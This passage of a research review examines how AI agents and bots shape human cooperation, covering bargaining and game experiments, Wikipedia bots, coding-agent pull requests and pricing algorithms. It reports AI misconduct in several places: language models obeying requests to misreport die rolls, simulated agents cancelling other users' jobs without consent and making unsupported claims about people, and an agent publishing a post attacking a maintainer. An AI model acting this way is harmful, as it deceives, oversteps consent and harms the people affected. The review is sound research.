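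All the players were people. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know their own label. Because the researchers assigned the labels, a consistent difference in earnings between players labelled "Human" and those labelled "AI" would reflect how others responded to the labels.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of 72.5 pence a round and players labelled Human 87.9 pence, a gap of about 18 per cent. Players labelled AI joined the final deal in 83.5 per cent of rounds and earned 87.3 pence when they did. Players labelled Human joined in 88.2 per cent and earned 99.6 pence. Average earnings are the chance of joining multiplied by the earnings from joining, so the gap has two parts:

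Exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 93.5 = 4.4 pence

Worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × 0.859 = 10.6 pence

The multipliers, 93.5 pence and 0.859, are averages across the two labels. With these multipliers, worse terms account for 71 per cent of the gap and exclusion for 29 per cent. The parts add up to 15.0 pence rather than 15.4 because this calculation weights every round equally. The split is only descriptive, since the same bargaining determines both who joins and what they get.

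Players labelled AI received worse terms from the opening offers onward. When players faced one opponent of each kind, those labelled Human offered the Human 3.3 points and the AI 2.4, while those labelled AI offered 3.2 and 2.6. Even when all three players accepted the deal, those labelled AI earned about 12 pence less. A rule guaranteeing that every AI representative was included would not remove this part of the penalty. Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of game to study gender and found instead that women earned less mainly because others left them out.

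Exclusion was most visible in groups with two Humans and one AI. Roughly 46 per cent of their two-player deals were between the two Humans, compared with the third expected from random pairing. The gap in earnings was nearly twice as large in these groups (22.3 pence) as in groups with two AIs and one Human (11.7 pence).

Godazgar and colleagues told half of the groups that the AIs acted independently and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. If people exploit machines because doing so hurts nobody, the second description should have reduced the penalty, but the penalty was 16.0 pence with independent AIs and 14.8 pence with delegates. The experiment could not quite rule out that delegation changes the penalty by about 7 pence, or nearly half. The instructions also said only that players "might" have delegated, which is less explicit than telling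 people that a human receives the machine's earnings, as von Schenk and colleagues did. Still, someone who sends an AI to negotiate for her has little reason to expect others to treat it as they would treat her.

The experiment does not show why people offered the AI less. They may have thought it deserved less or expected it to accept less. About 9 per cent of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the AIs were real. The researchers report dropouts only for all labels combined, so differences between labels in who left the game could have affected the gap.

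### Why a shared pot can hide the penalty

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found no penalty for the AI label in a public goods game. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, labelled on screen as either human or AI. Each player had 100 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a pot, which was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Some bots always gave everything, some gave nothing, and others matched the group's previous average.

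Whatever the label, people's contributions started at around 40 to 50 tokens and fell gradually to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 5. People who had played with a supposed AI were also no less cooperative in a later prisoner's dilemma.

The two experiments gave people very different information. In the bargaining game, everyone could see each opponent's moves and offer each one a different number of points. In the public goods game, people saw only the group's total contribution, which mixed the bot's contribution with those of two humans, so they could not tell whether the bot had been generous or selfish. Contributions did not differ significantly even between groups whose bot gave everything and groups whose bot gave nothing. If people responded so little to the bot's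 behaviour, it is less surprising that they also ignored the AI label.

The game's payoffs also prevent players from exploiting the AI without hurting the two humans equally. A player who keeps one token takes 0.375 tokens from every other member of the group, human or artificial.

Mutzner and colleagues also suggest that a human majority protects cooperation. The bargaining results make this less likely as a general rule, because the penalty in those experiments was larger when most players appeared to be human. Pooled feedback is a better explanation, but nobody has yet tested it directly by running the same public goods game with individual contributions visible.

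The finding calls for some caution. The statistical model allowed for differences between individuals but not for people in the same group influencing each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than reported. The researchers also did not preregister the 5-token limit.

### Conversation, sanctions and experience

Unlike Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bots, the openly artificial partner in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) could talk. In the laboratory experiment, 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 80 per cent.

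Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 per cent. The extra chats probably added little because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It cooperated in the first round at least nine times in ten and rarely defected first, so there were few breakdowns in cooperation for further chats to fix.

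People who could chat before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human than with the AI, though this difference was borderline statistically significant and faded in the last three games. About 40 per cent appeared to cooperate unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15 per cent with a human. With a human, the most common strategy appeared to be tit-for-tat. These estimates are uncertain because almost everyone cooperated, and tit-for-tat looks the same as unconditional cooperation when the partner never defects.

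Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty once people could talk, but they did not separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the AI's behaviour. Their AI, GPT-5.2, cooperated more steadily than most people. Participants who believed it was human might have cooperated with it even more, which would have revealed a penalty for the label. The experiment also had no human pairs without chat, so it did not measure how large the penalty was before conversation removed it.

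All the LLM agents in the 1,152-person experiment described earlier could communicate, but only the fair ones matched humans in eliciting cooperation. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that the fair agents occasionally broke their promises to cooperate, as people also did, and still established cooperation as a norm. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, GPT-5.2's play was closest to tit-for-tat, so partners who exploited it risked retaliation. An agent that seems to tolerate anything may invite the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues observed.

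A later experiment by Makovi and others (2025), summarised by Mutzner and colleagues, found a machine penalty among people who believed that all their partners were machines. Allowing players to punish each other increased cooperation but did not remove the machine penalty. Only a combination of rewards and punishments removed it.

According to Godazgar and colleagues, research on partner choice suggests that disclosing an AI's identity affects whether people select it, and that this effect changes as people learn over repeated rounds. The change appears to favour trustworthy AI, judging by the title of the 2025 paper they cite, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*. A label can help a reliable AI partner in the long run, because people can only learn that AIs are reliable if they know which partners are AIs.

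The bargaining experiment found weaker signs of such learning. Among players labelled AI who could pair with either kind of opponent, the estimated share of two-player deals made with the Human fell from about 58 per cent in the first round to 47 per cent in the last. Players labelled Human showed no such change, and the advantage they gave Humans in their opening offers grew. The overall gap in earnings did not shrink reliably over the ten rounds. But the supposed AIs were people, so players had no reason to learn from experience that they were better partners than the Humans.

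### When the penalty appears, shrinks or vanishes

The penalty is largest when a person can single out the AI partner and profit at its expense without consequences, as second players could in the trust game. Bargaining is similar because a player can give the AI a smaller share without giving anyone else less.

People exploit AI partners less, or not at all, when they have little to gain from it or cannot single out the AI. In the stag hunt, players gained nothing by exploiting a cooperative AI, and in the public goods game they could not single it out. Repeated games with a partner that retaliates, or groups whose members can reward and punish each other, reduce the gain from exploitation. Everyone in Shirado and Christakis's colouring game wanted the same result, which helps explain why the bots could still be useful when players knew which neighbours were bots.

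How people treat an AI partner also depends, though less reliably, on who stands to lose. People were more generous when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings, but telling them that the AI might be acting on someone's behalf did not clearly help. The penalty for AI partners was smaller in Japan, which suggests that the size of all these effects may vary between countries.

The trade-off between transparency and cooperation is therefore not fixed. In 2019 it applied to a silent bot that people could not question or make an agreement with. GPT-5.2 was openly artificial, yet people cooperated with it in more than four rounds out of five after a single conversation. Researchers have yet to test whether conversation would increase cooperation as much in three-player bargaining, where two people can still agree to leave the AI out.

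## Experiments on how agents change relations between people

Someone who has just played ten rounds of a game against a bot may treat the next person differently. Researchers detect such spillover by measuring how people behave towards each other, either while an agent is involved or after it has gone.

### From a bot to the next person

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) tested whether interacting with bots affects how people then treat each other. They ran two experiments with 4,171 Americans. Participants first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma after being told that their partner was either a human or a bot. Each of these partners was in fact a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Participants then played ten more rounds with a real person.

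In the first experiment, people who thought they had played a bot had about half the odds (0.48 times) of cooperating with the new person, compared with people who thought they had played a human. For example, someone who would have cooperated 60 per cent of the time after playing a supposed human would do so about 42 per cent of the time after playing a supposed bot. The programs followed the same strategies under both labels, so the label must have caused the difference.

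People also cooperated more with the new person when the program had played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than when it had chosen at random. When it had always defected, they started at a similar level to those in the random condition but cooperated less as the rounds went on. These effects did not differ significantly between supposed bots and supposed humans. A bot that reciprocates or always cooperates can therefore make people more cooperative with each other, though they cooperate even more after a partner that plays the same way and that they believe is human.

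The first experiment may exaggerate the effect in ordinary encounters, because both people in each new pair came from the same condition and could reinforce each other's reluctance. The second experiment paired people regardless of condition, and Harrell and Traeger report spillover there too. They attribute part of it to people feeling less empathy when they believed their partner was a bot. Since they compared people who had met a bot with people who had met a supposed human, they cannot say whether the bot lowered cooperation or the supposed human raised it.

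Mutzner and colleagues found no such spillover from the bot's label or its strategy, perhaps because players in their public goods game could not single out the bot's contributions.

### Taking turns on a narrow road

An agent can also affect how people treat each other by changing the problem they face together. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people drive small robotic cars over the internet. Two players, each watching through a camera on their car, drove towards each other on a single-lane road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent, and a bonus of up to $1.50 shrank with time, so each player wanted the other to give way. Each pair played ten rounds.

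This is the game of chicken. If a clear run is worth 3 points and swerving costs 1, a player earns:

| | Other player goes straight | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes straight** | 0 (crash) | 3 |
| **She swerves** | 2 | 2 |

Players who both swerve every time earn 2 points a round. If they take turns giving way, each averages 2.5.

Some cars had braking assistance, which stopped the car once before an obstacle and gave its driver time to decide. Others had steering assistance, which swerved both cars off the road at the last moment. Two players who both went straight then lost no more time than if they had swerved by hand, so a player had nothing to lose by going straight. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". Fifteen pairs played under each combination:

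| Assistance | Rounds with turn-taking, no messages | Rounds with turn-taking, messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Messages helped people take turns, but not when their cars could steer themselves. Players with steering assistance sent a message in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 42 per cent for those driving manually, and they often drove past each other too fast to receive one.

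The payoffs explain much of this, because steering assistance left the players with little to agree on, but they don't explain the result for cars with both systems. Those cars stopped and then crawled off the road, so driving straight at each other took more time than swerving early, and taking turns earned players the most. Pairs still rarely took turns, even with messages. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the steering system also stopped people from seeing the road as a shared problem.

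In 15 further pairs, the researchers switched the steering assistance off after five rounds and told both players. The players could send messages, but they gave way no more often than would be expected with the assistance still on (P = 0.826). Another 15 pairs, who received assistance only halfway through, adapted quickly. The loss of turn-taking therefore persisted after the assistance was switched off, but the evidence covers only five rounds with the same partner. The pairs who lost assistance had never had a reason to establish turn-taking with each other, and 15 pairs are too few to rule out a partial recovery.

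How much the players lost is also debatable. Those with steering assistance reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner on average than manual drivers and crashed less. They earned more than players in any other condition, including those who took turns. But regardless of earnings, players were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, and steering assistance made giving way rare.

Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) used the game of chicken again in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*. They report that a more realistic setting encouraged reciprocity, but that AI assistance still made players self-centred.

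### A robot that admits mistakes

Steering assistance gave people less reason to deal with each other, but in an earlier experiment a robot's remarks had the opposite effect. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) put 153 people into 51 groups of three, each with a small humanoid robot as the fourth player. Over 30 rounds, the players built railway routes on tablets, and the whole group failed a round if any member failed. After each round, the robot in some groups made a "vulnerable" comment, such as admitting a mistake or telling a joke. In other groups, it made a neutral comment about the game or said nothing.

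People talked for an average of 254 seconds each with the vulnerable robot, 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one. Most of the extra talk was between people. Across all groups, they talked to human teammates for 178 minutes with the vulnerable robot and 83 minutes with the neutral one, and to the robot itself for 24 and 10 minutes respectively. With the vulnerable robot, people also responded to each other more as the game went on.

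Both talking robots seem to have evened out the conversation. With either one, a person's share of the talk differed from an equal third by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 17 points with the silent robot. People described groups with a vulnerable robot as more positive and more fun, but not as more supportive. Traeger and colleagues measured talk only during the game, so the three people may have gone back to saying little without the robot.

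Shirado and colleagues distinguish machines that support human decisions from machines that replace them. The talking robot and the braking system fit the first description, since people still had to solve the problem themselves. The two experiments differ in so many other ways that this explanation needs a separate test.

### Whether habits learned with chatbots carry over

Chatbots respond to curt orders as readily as to polite requests. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that people who get used to this start treating other people curtly too, which they call norm leakage. They expect sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users and agree too readily, to worsen this leakage by rewarding curtness.

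Schneier on Security's *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* (2024) gives its warning in the title, although its two writers had found themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT. A theoretical paper described in The Star's *Scientists warn about a creepy new AI side effect on humans* (2026) suggests that people drop slang and metaphor to make chatbots understand them, and learn to sound more like robots as a result.

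There is good evidence that people write differently to machines than to other people. *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency* compared requests for help on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, with requests to AI. Hedges such as "maybe" and polite words such as "please" almost disappeared when people asked an AI. The comparison does not show whether habits from writing to one audience carry over to the other.

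Experiments also show short-term effects on how people judge others. Gu and colleagues describe a series of experiments by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 people worked with GPT-4, presented either as an AI or as a human called Alex. Those who thought they were dealing with an AI used more demanding language, and then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the AI group would judge more harshly than one from the other group about 57 per cent of the time.

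Such effects may build into a lasting habit, but this is still a conjecture. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week study in which people who used AI more also reported socialising less. However, the study had no comparison group without AI, and people with less company may use chatbots more. A stronger test would randomly assign people to use chatbots heavily or not at all for several weeks, then record how they talk to other people.

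Chatbots can also affect relations between people through what they tell their users. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports an experiment in which people who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less likely to apologise and more convinced they were right. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), talking with chatbots changed people's moral judgements for at least two weeks. Those chatbots were steering people towards particular views, so the result is evidence of lasting persuasion, not of a habit carrying over.

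### Delegation and honesty

People who delegate to an agent deal with others through it, which may change what they are willing to do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by asking people to roll a die ten times and report the results. Each report earned as many cents as the number reported, so people could cheat by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it:

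| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues found nearly the same figures in two experiments, with 597 and 801 people. Their explanation is that people don't like to see themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the machine, so people don't have to ask plainly for a lie by writing "if I roll a 1, report a 6".

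The controls may account for part of the difference. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14 per cent of the time, close to the observed rate. But the results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels. In the second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method was available, which suggests they were not seeking out the easiest way to cheat.

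In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. People asked for no more cheating from the machine than from the human, but the machines were much more likely to obey. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. About half of the human agents refused such requests, although they earned more by obeying, so delegating to a machine instead can remove a person who might have prevented the cheating.

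The most effective safeguard was adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's instructions. These four models date from 2023 and 2024. Later ones may behave differently, but not necessarily more honestly, since GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to restrain.

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. The technology news site Verdict reported on experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma involving cars. The volunteers cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove themselves, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The researchers concluded that the short-term reward for selfishness, such as getting ahead by not letting another car into the queue, is less obvious to someone programming a car in advance.

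Both results are plausible, because distance from an act can weaken temptation as well as guilt. Which effect is stronger may depend on who is harmed. The people who misreported their die rolls took money only from the experimenters, while selfish drivers harmed other players. Han and colleagues list the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. People who delegate may also get a worse deal from others, as players labelled AI did in the bargaining experiment.

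### One agent each or one for everyone

When everyone in a group delegates to an agent, the agents have to coordinate. Suppose four researchers share an overnight budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Each has one job that needs 50 million tokens. Two of the jobs are worth 10 points to the group and two are worth 2, and an unfinished job is worth nothing.

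| Who decides | What happens | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four | It runs the two 10-point jobs | 20 |
| Four agents, first come, first served | Any two jobs finish | 12 on average |
| Four agents, all starting at once | Each job gets 25 million tokens and none finishes | 0 |

Every agent here may be trying to serve its own user well. An agent with a 2-point job could help the group by holding back, but its user would lose 2 points. The group would benefit only if agents with more valuable jobs used the tokens.

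Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied problems like this in 77 scenarios. The settings were simulated and no real users took part. The researchers compared a single coordinator acting for all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send each other messages. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the results were:

| Shared resource | Measure | One coordinator | Separate agents |
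|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value achieved, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, agents ordered food and booked travel for groups in which one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

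The causes varied. With the token budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished, as in the example. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank jobs by value, but teams of 16 did not.

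Group orders often went wrong because the agent placed the order before receiving a special request. The request was nearly always sent to that agent, but the agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Of these reruns, 73 per cent met the request, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the software.

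In the clinic, for four of the five models, agents that could not message each other did at least as well as those that could, probably because they could still read shared patient notes. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven very small language models compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. Whether more sophisticated agents improved the group's results depended on how much room there was per agent.

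Some of the agents' behaviour could cause trouble between their users. With the token budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a measure of the group's total output would favour it. In the group orders, Claude agents made unsupported claims about a person in more than half of the runs. Language models made the judgements about consent and unsupported claims, which the researchers did not check against human ratings. The simulation had no real users, so it cannot show how a researcher would react on learning that a colleague's agent had cancelled her work overnight.

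## Records of bots at work on Wikipedia, in open-source projects and in markets

Wikipedia and the code-hosting site GitHub keep public logs of what every account did and when. These logs cover far more activity than any laboratory study could, and the people involved have a real stake in the outcome, such as the accuracy of an article or the security of a program. But the logs lack random assignment and don't record what an account's owner intended. Mostly because intentions are missing, two research teams drew opposite conclusions from similar data on Wikipedia's bots.

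### How Wikipedia runs its bots

Bots usually make up less than 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia's editors, but they made about 15 per cent of all edits in 2014, as Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues report in *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016). Bots undo vandalism, check spelling, look for copyright violations, greet newcomers and maintain links between articles. In some small language editions they have made more than half of the edits, mainly by adding links.

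Anyone who wants to run a bot on the articles of English Wikipedia must first apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that has existed in some form since 2004. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the process. The group approves a bot for one well-defined task at a time, and any editor can raise objections. The bot edits from its own account, usually with a "flag" that hides its edits from the feed of recent changes by default, and attaches a short summary to each edit. If the operator does not respond to complaints, the group can withdraw its approval. Any administrator can also temporarily block a malfunctioning bot.

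In February 2013, Adam Shoreland applied to have his bot, Addbot, remove links that other bots had maintained for years. The links, hidden in each Wikipedia article, led to its counterparts in other languages, and a new central database, Wikidata, had made them redundant. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group approved the task, Addbot's 32nd, within two days. In 20 days that March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots. This was planned, but it would have looked destructive to someone who saw only the edit log.

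### Whether the bots fought each other

An editor who restores an earlier version of a page, and so undoes someone else's change, has made a revert. Researchers often use reverts as a sign of conflict because software can detect them in any language. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts among 1,549 bots in 13 language editions during Wikipedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia they found:

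| | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts per 1,000 edits | 2 | 79 |
| Pairs in which each had reverted the other | 46% | 9% |

They described "sterile 'fights'" that sometimes continued for years, and blamed the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate. But the second row shows that bots reverted each other so many times only because they made so many edits. The researchers also traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between languages, and expected this conflict to have ended once Wikidata took over the links.

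Geiger and Halfaker repeated the analysis for seven languages up to the end of 2016 and found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in an article. Many of the bots were fixing redirects, pages that send readers from an alternative title to the article itself. In 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a bot called Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the same redirect, which restored its earlier text. By the standard definition, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, but both bots ran the same code and the disagreement was between the two human editors.

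Bots describe their task in each edit summary, so Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by searching the summaries for more than 60 patterns of wording, then checked random samples by hand. Fixing redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8 per cent of the reverts in articles. They estimated that no more than 4 per cent could be conflict. When they counted only reverts without a routine explanation, made within 180 days by two bots that had clashed more than once on the same page, 3,007 remained, or about 0.5 per cent.

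They also found that in 93.9 per cent of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on that page. This is compatible with the 46 per cent in the table, because the earlier study counted a pair as reciprocal if the two bots had reverted each other anywhere on Wikipedia. Two bots that both fix redirects will eventually overwrite each other's work on different pages, even if they never revert back and forth on the same page.

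The data favour Geiger and Halfaker's reading, though the 0.5 per cent figure may be too low for the earlier period. Their data include the removal of the old language links, which added many harmless cases to the total and helped raise reverts between bots in English articles from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013. Both researchers had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, but they published their data and code for others to check.

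A few of the fights were real. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug. Mathbot and FrescoBot reformatted the same links 41 times between 2010 and 2012 before anyone noticed. The developers did not disagree in either case. Slow, repetitive conflicts like the second may be easy to miss because bots don't get tired or complain.

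### Wikipedia's rules for language models

The approval system suits a bot whose task can be described in one sentence. An LLM agent can write on any subject, so its approval for one task is much less useful for predicting its next edit.

In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter guideline on text from large language models (LLMs), as Adair reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). The old guideline only prohibited using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch, while the new one also prohibits adding LLM-generated content to existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. More than 40 editors joined the discussion, and support was overwhelming. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, said it addressed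 growing problems with both people and AI agents using LLMs to create content.

The policy may be difficult to enforce. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it warns editors not to rely on writing style alone to decide whether a model wrote something. They should look instead at whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards and at the contributor's editing history. Someone therefore has to check the content itself, which can take far longer than generating it. Repeat offenders risk suspension or a permanent ban, which they can appeal.

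Wikipedia cofounder Jimmy Wales says in AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that he does not trust AI enough to let it edit directly, but that agents could alert human editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

### Agents that submit code

Anyone can read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, review it and either merge it into the code or close it.

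In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The account ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an LLM agent act with little supervision. The request offered a minor speed improvement in response to a task labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use to attract newcomers (Willison, 2026). When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, closed the request, the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh describes the aftermath in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent published an apology within days, but the post attacking Shambaugh stayed online.

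Most pull requests from agents are uneventful. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected 456,535 pull requests opened by five coding agents up to June 2025. OpenAI's Codex opened about 90 per cent of these in less than two months. In the more popular projects, maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's.

Acceptance rates for pull requests vary widely between agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average rates from 83 per cent for Codex to 45 per cent for GitHub's Copilot, with higher rates for documentation and other maintenance work than for new features and bug fixes. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of them, and merged just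 over half of those without further changes.

Such rates depend partly on which projects people use agents for. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a later comparison by Watanabe and others that reduces this problem by looking at the same authors in the same projects. It still finds that maintainers merged fewer Claude Code requests than human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) locates the gap at the approval step. Within the same projects, third parties approved agents' requests less often than people's, but maintainers merged approved requests from both at the same rate. Reviewers may have found more wrong with the agents' code, or they may have been less willing to look at it, and the logs don't show which.

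### Who checks the agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. Of those with a review, 59 per cent had comments only from other agents and 10 per cent only from people. Maintainers may read a request without commenting, so people probably looked at a larger share than the records show.

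A comment from a maintainer's account may not come from the maintainer. In one project studied in *Merged, Not Measured*, 220 of 283 pull requests from agents had a comment from a maintainer's account announcing a review by "a crew of AI Agents".

Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 68 per cent of pull requests that only people had commented on and 45 per cent of those that only review agents had. People may choose to review the more promising requests, so the difference doesn't show that human review improves code.

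Reviewing AI-generated code seems to take somewhat more work per request. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners, most of the extra effort came from missing information. Respondents were willing to review AI-written changes with a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to do the contributor's share of the work.

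Maintainers may also have more to review. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, used activity in 294 projects during 2023 and 2024 to forecast activity in 2025 without a surge in AI use. The projects received 6.8 per cent more pull requests than forecast, which is about 520 more a week in total and fewer than two more per project. The share merged was about 1 per cent lower than forecast. The "flood" that maintainers describe is hard to see in these averages, although individual projects had much larger increases.

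People who contributed only once fared much worse. Maintainers merged 18 per cent fewer of their requests than forecast, roughly two in five instead of one in two. These contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra requests a week, so most of the increase came from people who contributed repeatedly. One-time contributors may have submitted worse code with AI's help, or maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers. In the second case, AI would have affected how people treat each other. Afroz and colleagues excluded accounts marked as bots, so their results mostly concern people who use AI. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in 2025.

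Security reports show the clearest sign of strain. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They ended the programme in January 2026, after six years, because the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

### What maintainers changed

Maintainers have mostly responded by setting conditions on the use of AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched 2,000 popular projects and found AI policies in about one in eight. With 36 well-known projects and organisations added, they had 281 policies to classify:

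| Rule | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI in code | 14.9% |
| Require a person to understand, review or test the work | 67.3% |
| Require disclosure of AI use | 48.8% |
| Make the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbid AI-written comments and discussion | 27.8% |

Projects were thus more likely to forbid AI in conversation than in code. Many maintainers enjoy helping a newcomer improve, and Afroz and colleagues quote one who complained of "doing free work for robots".

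The policies also contain defences against low-quality submissions, most commonly closing them with little or no review, followed in frequency by banning the people responsible and prohibiting fully autonomous agents. The Vitest project, which develops a testing tool, labels submissions from suspected agents "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, put offenders on a public list that other projects can use. The policy of llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, includes an instruction for agents to remove the project from their list of targets, which works only if an agent reads the file and complies.

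Some defences also keep people out. PocketBase, for example, temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who was not already a collaborator. In Afroz and colleagues' survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 73 per cent said they were likely to tighten automated tests and 71 per cent to reject obviously suspect submissions without review. Only 34 per cent said they were likely to recruit more people to sort submissions, although this would keep a project more open.

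### Prices set by software

Software can keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €150 a day until the other responds, and then both earn €60. If the rival takes a week to respond, the cut brings in an extra €350, and a price war would have to last about nine days to cancel that gain. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the cut gains almost nothing, so each owner has a reason to keep the price high without speaking to the other.

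Q-learning algorithms try different prices and gradually favour those that have earned the most over time. In simulations, they learned to set anti-competitive prices without being told to and without communicating with each other, according to the 2024 review by Tsvetkova and colleagues. The review also reports that a laboratory market mixing people with such algorithms was more collusive than markets with only people.

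Field research has also linked pricing software to higher petrol prices. But petrol stations choose whether to use the software, and those that do may differ in other ways, such as how many competitors are nearby. The laboratory result makes it more plausible that the software itself contributes to higher prices.

Fast bots can also discourage people from returning to a market. In online auctions, "sniping" programs bid at the last moment. First-time bidders who lose to one are less likely to take part in another auction, while the programs' owners gain little or nothing.

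### Problems the three settings share

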